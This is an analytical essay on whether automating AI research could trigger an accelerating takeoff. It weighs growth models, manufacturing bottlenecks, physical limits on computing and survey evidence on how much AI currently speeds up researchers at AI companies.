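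This conclusion doesn't depend much on how one counts researchers. By the narrowest of Bloom and colleagues' industry-wide counts, effort rose eightfold, and each doubling of effort yielded about seven doublings of density. By the broadest, effort rose 26-fold, and each doubling yielded between four and five. Computation per dollar is a slightly better measure than density, because an AI researcher's running costs depend on it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about the same figure for computation per dollar, five doublings for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research.

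"All the inputs" includes laboratories and equipment, which AI researchers would not supply. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, and so lowers the five doublings to three. It then raises the estimate to six because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI. Finally, it lowers the estimate to four because the easiest improvements have already been made. The step from three to six is little more than a guess, but without it the estimate would still be well above one, the threshold for acceleration.

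### How much automation would be enough

Both arguments so far assume that AI does all the research in a field. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask what happens if it does only part. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others. Better chips, for instance, make it cheaper to run AI researchers, who can improve both software and chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

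Without the economic loop, the condition for software and hardware comes down to

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Here f_S is the share of software research that AI does, and f_H is its share of hardware research. β_S and β_H measure diminishing returns in each field. When a technology improves by 1%, research effort must rise by β% to keep it improving at the same rate. Davidson and colleagues use 0.2 for hardware, about 1 for software and 3.1 for the wider economy. The hardware value comes from the history of Moore's law and is the reciprocal of the five doublings, 1/5.

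To see where the condition comes from, suppose the total capacity of AI researchers rises by 1%. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, effort in that field rises by about 0.2%, which is enough to sustain a further 1% improvement in hardware, because 0.2 divided by 0.2 is 1. The improved hardware then raises the capacity of AI researchers by another 1%, and growth continues at a steady exponential rate. If improvements across all the fields together raise that capacity by more than the original 1%, growth accelerates.

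| What AI does | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 0.2/0.2 = 1 | At the threshold |
| All software research | 1/1 = 1 | At the threshold |
| About 17% of both | 0.167/1 + 0.167/0.2 = 1 | At the threshold |
| All software research and 5% of hardware research | 1/1 + 0.05/0.2 = 1.25 | Above the threshold |

Hardware matters so much in this model because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns than almost anything else economists have measured. One percentage point of automation in hardware research counts for as much as five in software research. Research in the wider economy counts for very little. Even if AI did all of it, that would add only 1/3.1, or about 0.3.

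The last row of the table resembles the case Davidson and colleagues simulated. They assumed AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and based the remaining inputs on recent trends in AI progress. The model reached a singularity within six years.

That date depends heavily on β_S, the value for software, which is much less certain than the one for chips. If β_S were 1.4 instead of 1, the sum in the last row would be about 0.96, and growth would slow down unless the economic loop made up the difference. The simulation is best read as showing that a takeoff within a few years is consistent with plausible numbers, not as a forecast of one.

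### What the thresholds take for granted

The 20% threshold for hardware counts only automation beyond what computers already did in chip research. This partly explains why the industry hasn't already taken off, even though, as Kitchen noted, engineers have long used computers to design chips. The measured β_H of 0.2 already includes that help, because Bloom and colleagues counted research spending but not the growing power of the engineers' computers. If computers had in effect done a tenth of chip research all along, the true β_H would be 0.3, and AI would have to do 30% of the research to reach the threshold, 20 percentage points more than computers did before.

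A more serious problem is that the condition assumes a large quantity of AI work on some tasks can partly substitute for human work on the rest. Under that assumption, if AI does 20% of the research and its capacity grows a millionfold, total research effort rises about 16-fold and keeps rising as capacity grows. But faster programming may not help a laboratory that is waiting for someone to repair a machine.

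In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research with tasks that are poorer substitutes for one another. People move to the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks set a ceiling on progress. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, AI that does 20% of the tasks can raise research effort to at most about 1.8 times what people achieve alone, however many copies run. At 90% of the tasks the ceiling is about 370 times, and at 99% it is about 130,000 times.

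If hardware research works like this, automating a fixed 20% of it is far too little for a lasting takeoff, and the automated share has to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues also considered such bottlenecks, and found that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. A takeoff would then depend more on how fast AI's share of research is growing than on how large it is, and nobody knows which tasks will take longest to automate.

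The condition also includes no separate penalty for the duplication that comes with parallel work. Adding one makes little difference if it applied equally in the past, because its effect is already in the data. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation on the assumption that a 1% increase in researchers raises useful effort by only 0.75%. Research productivity in chips then fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which implies a β_H of about 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by 0.75 gives a threshold that is still about 20%.

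Duplication would raise the threshold only if it became worse than before. Bloom and colleagues think it could well be a bigger problem if someone tried to double the amount of research within a year, and a takeoff would require several such doublings. But copies of one AI system might coordinate better than rival companies do.

Finally, the equations treat time as continuous, so every improvement starts to help immediately. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, growth would be faster than exponential for a while and then settle into a very fast exponential, before physical limits slowed it further.

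### The argument from software alone

The software loop has the lowest odds but attracts the most attention, because it needs no new factories.

Automated AI research would also start with a very large workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may not be true at first.

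Whether this workforce would keep accelerating depends on how many times software improves twofold when cumulative research effort doubles. Economists call this number the return on research, and as with chips, it must be above one for the acceleration to continue. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of it from Epoch AI's studies of several kinds of software. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

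These figures cover only efficiency gains, meaning the same results with less computation or data. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing number of computers for their experiments, while in a software-only takeoff that number would be fixed. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range is consistent with either a takeoff or no takeoff.

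Progress could still be fast with a return below one. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the return is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within ten months. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the same improvement takes about 11 weeks. The slowing case is not a takeoff in the sense of faster-than-exponential growth, but it could be very disruptive if AI was already as capable as a human expert.

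Chan and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, have updated this argument. They cite central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though in two of the three the plausible range extends below one. At the average of these estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, as it would at today's pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

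The average implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This input to the calculation is hard to believe, because duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, and the return on research stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If it made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the speed-up would take nearly four years. Growth still accelerates in all these cases, but the time available to react differs a great deal.

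The estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from extra computers, because the historical data cover a period when AI companies' computing power grew rapidly. Some ideas help mainly at large scale. The transformer, for example, improves on older networks a lot in big models but fairly little in smaller ones. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers would find fewer ideas of this kind. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates too high, but point out that leaving out other things, such as improvements made after pretraining, would make them too low.

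### More copies or better ones

Most of these calculations treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli thinks this is a mistake. No number of first-year computer science students working together could plausibly do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies of a mediocre AI system might fail for the same reason.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how much research a given set of computers can do on the tasks that AI already performs, while capability determines which tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, a huge AI workforce eventually sits idle until people finish the remaining tasks, whereas improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without adding to the workforce. A software takeoff needs both to have a return above one, and the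 lower return determines its speed.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli used the length of the software or research tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Combined with assumptions about how many long tasks there are, this trend gives a return of about 3.5. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, a takeoff occurred in 49% of the runs.

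Tadepalli's 49% is very close to Forethought's 50%, but the two figures don't mean the same thing. Forethought's accounts for the limited supply of computers for experiments. Tadepalli's model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, so a shortage of computers for experiments or training would lower the 49%. The other estimates are not independent of one another, since Tom Davidson helped write the work on the three loops, the 2026 growth model and both of the main software-only arguments.

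The result depends mostly on how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which can be measured. Takeoff occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this speed differ by a factor of about ten. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether a takeoff happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

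## The case against takeoff: delays, bottlenecks and physical limits

Engineers have to train a new model or manufacture a new chip before it can help, and that takes time even if the design work takes almost none. The growth equations omit this delay, so in them every improvement starts to help at once.

### What singular growth requires

Ord compares AI self-improvement to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Nobody hears the steps, and an engineer can safely treat the rise as continuous. A round of AI improvement can last months or years, so the steps matter much more.

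Ord proved a theorem about improvement that comes in rounds. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and Aₙ the ability of the AI systems after it. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and

Aₙ eventually exceeds every level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount of ability. If ability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't raise it past that ceiling. But if the generation times have a finite sum and ability grows without limit over the rounds, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and ability passes every level by then.

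Even enormous gains in each round don't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its present value. Starting from 2, ability goes to 8, then to 2,048, then to a number with more than 600 digits. Ability still never becomes infinite, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability then becomes infinite after about 100 years, although the first ten rounds add less than 3. So a model can have a singularity and still describe very slow progress for most of the time before it.

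Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time, for example if ability squares each year. The percentage growth rate can also rise because the generation time is falling, then level off when the generation time stops falling.

Ord expects the generation time to stop falling. The software around a model can redesign itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he thinks they would soon run out of improvements unless the rest changed too.

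### A worked example with a fixed delay

Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years to produce and doubles chip speed. Yudkowsky counts all of that time as design work that faster AI designers can shorten, so his series adds up to four years. Suppose instead, for illustration, that design takes 18 months and manufacture takes six. Each doubling of speed halves the design time, but manufacture always takes six months.

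| Doubling | Design (months) | Manufacture (months) | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 9 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 4th | 2.3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 6 | 8.0 |

It takes 36 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 6n months to complete n doublings, so ten doublings take about eight years. They would take 20 years at the original pace, and just under four if all the time were design time. By the tenth round, design takes about a day, while manufacture still takes six months.

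Chip speed grows by about 41% a year at first, and this rate climbs towards 300% a year, or one doubling every six months. Growth is faster than exponential while the rate is climbing, then settles into a steady exponential. There is no singularity, because that would require infinitely many doublings in a finite time, and each doubling takes at least six months.

The outcome changes if manufacturing also keeps getting faster. If each round cut the manufacturing time by 10%, manufacturing would take 60 months in total and design 36, so the model would reach a singularity after eight years. But in the 51st round, the factory would have to produce the new chips in less than a day.

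Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. It would start with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI took over more of their work, the generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually it would level off as ability approached some limit. The worked example shows the two middle phases but not the levelling off.

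People living through this process could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity. Ord points out that if ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued, it would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ability would still multiply by about 1,300 in a year, so this growth might be almost as worrying as a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

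### The slowest necessary step

The fixed six months of manufacturing in the chip example are a bottleneck. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains the general problem with a case from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. In the chip example, the six months are a quarter of the original two years, so doublings can come at most four times as often.

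AI research has many steps of this kind. Besides training each new model, even purely digital researchers have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, as Genewein and colleagues note. Better chips often require better lithography machines to print the circuit patterns, and engineers have to build those machines and install them in factories first. Thorstad adds mining, power generation and power distribution, and doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

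Judging results could also become a bottleneck. To improve general intelligence, developers need tests that show which changes helped, including tests of abilities beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to produce such tests fast enough, and think self-improvement might stall or go backwards without them. Epoch found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes this a practical worry, at least for research that can't be scored automatically.

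Forethought replies that the slow steps would get faster. AI would take over the quickest ones first, and the resulting progress would help engineers shorten the others, for instance by inventing faster ways to build factories. Some improvements also avoid the longest waits. NVIDIA can often send a new chip design to existing factories without refitting them, and developers can improve a trained model in days instead of training a new one.

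In theory, these waits could become very short. Effective compute now doubles about every three months, and Forethought thinks it could conceivably double daily one day. A population of fruit flies can double in days, and each new fly's brain is a tiny computer. But unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and no factory can reproduce remotely as a fly does. The comparison shows that physics permits fast copying of some kinds of computer, but it doesn't show how long engineers would need to achieve it.

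Forethought describes three futures it finds fairly plausible. In the first, software and chip design don't accelerate on their own, and a takeoff starts slowly once robots can build chip factories. In the second, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000, then slows until the hardware loops start. In the third, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays before the software gains run out.

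These futures differ mainly in how much AI can achieve before it has to wait for factories. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against a hardware takeoff that begins within weeks of general AI, but a weaker one against a takeoff that begins some years later, because bottlenecks that last a year may not last ten. Whether a takeoff could happen in software alone depends mainly on how much a fixed number of computers would slow down experiments, which researchers have begun to measure.

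### How much room physics leaves

Even if every delay could shrink, computers can't improve without limit. The minimum energy for erasing one bit, which also limits the brain's computation, comes from a 1961 argument by the physicist Rolf Landauer:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt could therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

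A chip that does 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 1,000 watts, as recent AI chips roughly do, uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is about 350 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a single multiplication on ordinary circuits erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, the chip uses around a million times the minimum energy for that multiplication.

This agrees with Forethought's estimate for chips, which is one of three estimates of how far each feedback loop could raise effective compute before it came close to physical limits:

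| Loop | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² | 10⁵ to learn as efficiently as a person, then perhaps 10⁷ beyond that |
| Chip technology | About 10⁶ | 10² with the present kind of chip, and the rest from approaching Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | About 10⁵ | Energy available on Earth; a further 10⁹ if people captured all the sun's output |

If all three loops ran to their limits using only Earth's energy, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10²³. Forethought estimates that if ability kept rising with effective compute as it has recently, software alone would allow about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chip technology would allow about two more, and chip production another two to five.

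The software figure is by far the least certain. Forethought gives it as 10¹³ in one place and 10¹² in another. Forethought assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. A brain would use that many in about 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Carlsmith's main method allows for a rate 100 times higher or lower. The remaining factor of 10⁷ is an estimate of how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and there is little evidence about that. On the other hand, the total leaves out ways to improve software other than training.

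The limit for chips is also less firm than it looks, because Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than this minimum, but nobody has built a practical one.

High physical limits leave room for a long takeoff, but it would not necessarily be quick, and the nearest limits may matter more than the final ones. The present kind of chip can improve only about another hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. In the worked example, the designers would reach that limit in about six and a half years. To continue, they would need a different kind of chip, and probably new factories to make it.

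Ord lists several other ceilings that AI could hit well below the limits of physics. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible program. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game that heavily favored its opponent, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. An intelligence explosion might also stop early because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels.

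Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything strange happening. A system that gets 99% of tasks right fails on average once every 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once every 1,000. At 100%, the number of tasks per failure is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Tadepalli estimated progress in capability using the length of task that an AI can complete, which behaves similarly. An explosive rise in such a measure would be weaker evidence of a takeoff than the same rise in the speed of research.

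### Whether hardware is about to stop improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on less hardware, thinks the practical limits are much closer. In a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argued that people who expect superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it happens in physical machines.

His central technical point is that moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does. A chip has to bring numbers together from different parts of its memory before it can combine them, and smaller transistors improve the arithmetic much more than the movement. Designers could easily build a chip capable of far more arithmetic, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use that capacity.

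Dettmers claims that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic on shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers saves a great deal, but there is little left to cut. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

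He also holds that "linear progress needs exponential resources" in every field. New ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each equal step takes several times the resources of the last. Until recently, he argues, chips improved fast enough to meet AI's growing needs. Without such rapid improvement, he expected the current way of scaling up AI to last one or two more years. A superintelligence would also need exponentially more resources, so he thinks it would fill gaps in what AI can do but not set off a runaway process.

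Dettmers does think AI is useful. In an essay a month later, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and said that they had produced most of the essay.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and that the figure is often below 10% when people use the finished models. Better software could recover much of the rest. Fu added that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so the newest hardware had not yet had its full effect. Together AI sells computing services, so it gains if customers believe more progress is coming.

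Fu's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI had already reached its limits, but they don't show that growth can continue forever. Raising chip use from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, only slightly more than two doublings. The low figures also fit Dettmers's explanation, because chips often stand idle while they wait for data. The two men disagree about how much of that waiting programmers can remove.

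The hardware of 2026 gives each of them some support. NVIDIA's Rubin chips, that year's generation, fit about 1.4 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as the previous generation, Blackwell. With faster clocks, this implies about twice the speed on 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA announced a larger gain, 3.3 times, for 8-bit arithmetic. A doubling is meaningful, so the claim that these chips would no longer improve was too strong. But Dettmers's claim was about performance per dollar, so a doubling in speed would count against it only if the new racks cost less than twice as much as the old ones.

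Using shorter numbers could also still speed up training. Researchers have done most of a training run in 4-bit arithmetic and finished it in 16-bit, and the model ended up as accurate as one trained in 16-bit throughout. Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, so this could save a lot of time, as Fu expected. But developers can make this saving only once, as Dettmers said.

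AI itself kept improving. Between March and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79%. This doesn't refute Dettmers's view of chips, since better training may account for most of the gain. But it does show that AI can keep improving for at least a while without dramatic progress in hardware.

His general rule about resources is hard to reconcile with the history of chips, where transistor density rose about two-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. He could answer that such gains have ended, but then the rule is a forecast about chips and not a law that holds in every field. He also calls the transformer close to physically optimal. That may be true of how it moves data around a chip, but children can learn from far less text, which suggests that the transformer is far from optimal as a learner.

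### Whether anyone has justified the growth assumption

Thorstad makes a more general case, which doesn't depend on any particular chip. He is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In 2022 he called this assumption implausible. The published version, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), calls it "undersupported", which is easier to defend. He thinks growth of this kind is so unusual that people should give it a low probability until its supporters produce strong evidence.

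One of his warnings comes from population growth. A well-known 1960 model fitted past population figures with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. A curve that fits the past very well can still be useless for predicting how long growth will last.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

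Part of this contrast depends on the scale. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The most important scale for a takeoff is how much useful research a system can do. Neither the studies of games and weather nor transistor counts measure that.

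Thorstad then examines the philosophers' arguments for a takeoff. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is not evidence about later rounds of self-improvement. He also criticizes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which modeled the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. Bostrom supposed that computing had doubled every 18 months with constant effort, in which case difficulty would be inversely proportional to ability. If AI then supplied the effort, the exponent r in the growth equation would be 2, and growth would be singular.

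As Thorstad says, the effort was not constant. But correcting this mistake only lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, well above the threshold of 1, because density still doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to density. It therefore supports an explosion in the amount of research, but not in how clever each researcher is.

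*Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, replies to critics of this kind. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to support than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer evidence from machine learning for the strong version. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that copies of one AI researcher are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and background. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that when a company hires many people, each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last. The reader replied that a company staffed entirely by copies would still share the same blind spots. Shared blind spots and weaker recruits both seem to be real problems, and nobody knows which would be larger.

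Research on returns and automation has supplied some of the evidence Thorstad asked for, but it covers only a limited stretch of past progress. Ord shows mathematically that whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of improvement, so today's returns, whether high or low, can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has justified assuming explosive growth over many orders of magnitude. His case is much weaker against a takeoff lasting only a few doublings.

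In a 2017 essay on intelligence explosions, Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, mathematics and computers, which scientists use to make more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much in the first half of the 20th century as in the second. He attributed this to friction that grows with the system, since the remaining problems are harder, newcomers have more to learn, and a larger community is harder to coordinate. He expected self-improving AI to meet the same friction.

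The best reply to Chollet's comparison is that the feedback loop in science is incomplete, because a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. A country has to raise and educate them, which takes over 20 years and doesn't get much quicker as physics advances. An advance in AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers almost immediately. Genewein and colleagues also think a company could run 20 times as many within hours by giving them priority over other work. Chollet's comparison also relies on a rough judgement of how important different discoveries are, since physics has no unit of progress. But his point about coordination still applies, because thousands of AI researchers would also have to find, check and use one another's results.

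Change could be drastic even if sceptics are right about all of this. Ord ends by cautioning that AI might make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its growth. Better algorithms now reduce the computation a given task needs by a factor of about three each year. Ten years of such progress in one year would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000, even though growth would still be no faster than exponential.

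## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research and chipmaking

AI progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next one enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combined the available measurements to estimate how strong this feedback is. They concluded that it was not yet strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, but it seemed to be getting stronger.

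### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities. AI progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if the product is above one:

return on research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimated the return on research by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. In the estimates they used, the efficiency of algorithms roughly tripled each year, as did the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so they set the return at 1.

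The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It estimates the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point.

Nobody has measured the effect of capability on research directly, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

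For AI progress to sustain itself at a steady pace, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive. Researchers can then improve the algorithms by another 15%, which adds another point, and so on. This loop fades if the productivity gain is smaller and speeds up if it is larger.

One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding tool Claude Code. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that works out to a compounded gain of 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

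Every input to this calculation is rough, and plausible changes to them can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI has doubled researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who account for a third of research spending | 15% | 3% |

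The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who counted improvements at every stage of training. If that figure and the other inputs are right, the loop has already passed the threshold, but the other inputs are probably too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the staff who reported it were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

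An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain would have been about 6% per point at first and 19% at the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been rising like this, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

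They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done this if the models weren't useful. But the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and the statement doesn't include the current share.

### How much faster researchers work

The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

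METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers at about the same time. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the display adds little to the project.

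Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. AI made them about 19% slower, but they believed it had made them faster. Their estimate of its effect was off by about 40 percentage points.

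METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Its central estimates were that AI saved returning programmers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both ranges included no gain. Some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they avoided or abandoned tasks they had to do by hand, which probably hid some of the largest gains. Others worked on something else while the AI ran and couldn't say how long a task had taken. These problems have made it hard to run the experiment that first exposed the weakness of self-reports.

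Company records don't rely on people's memories, but they measure how much code was written rather than how productive engineers were. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A program can be longer than it needs to be, so more code doesn't always mean more work was done.

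Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had been operating without them, so they were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the same doubt about the poll, arguing that a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect very capable AI much sooner.

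80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* put the gain for researchers at leading companies at only 3% to 30%, though with somewhat older models. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up AI research, but by much less than eightfold. It is weaker evidence on whether the gain is accelerating. METR's respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, an increase of about half. They expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 in March 2027, a further increase of a quarter.

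AI models have been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. But the speedup began in April 2024, before AI systems could do much research, and roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length. The speedup is therefore better evidence that people found a good new method than that AI had begun to improve itself.

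### Whether research needs more chips as well as more minds

If a company had a million AI researchers but could run only ten large experiments a year, most of their ideas would go untested. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

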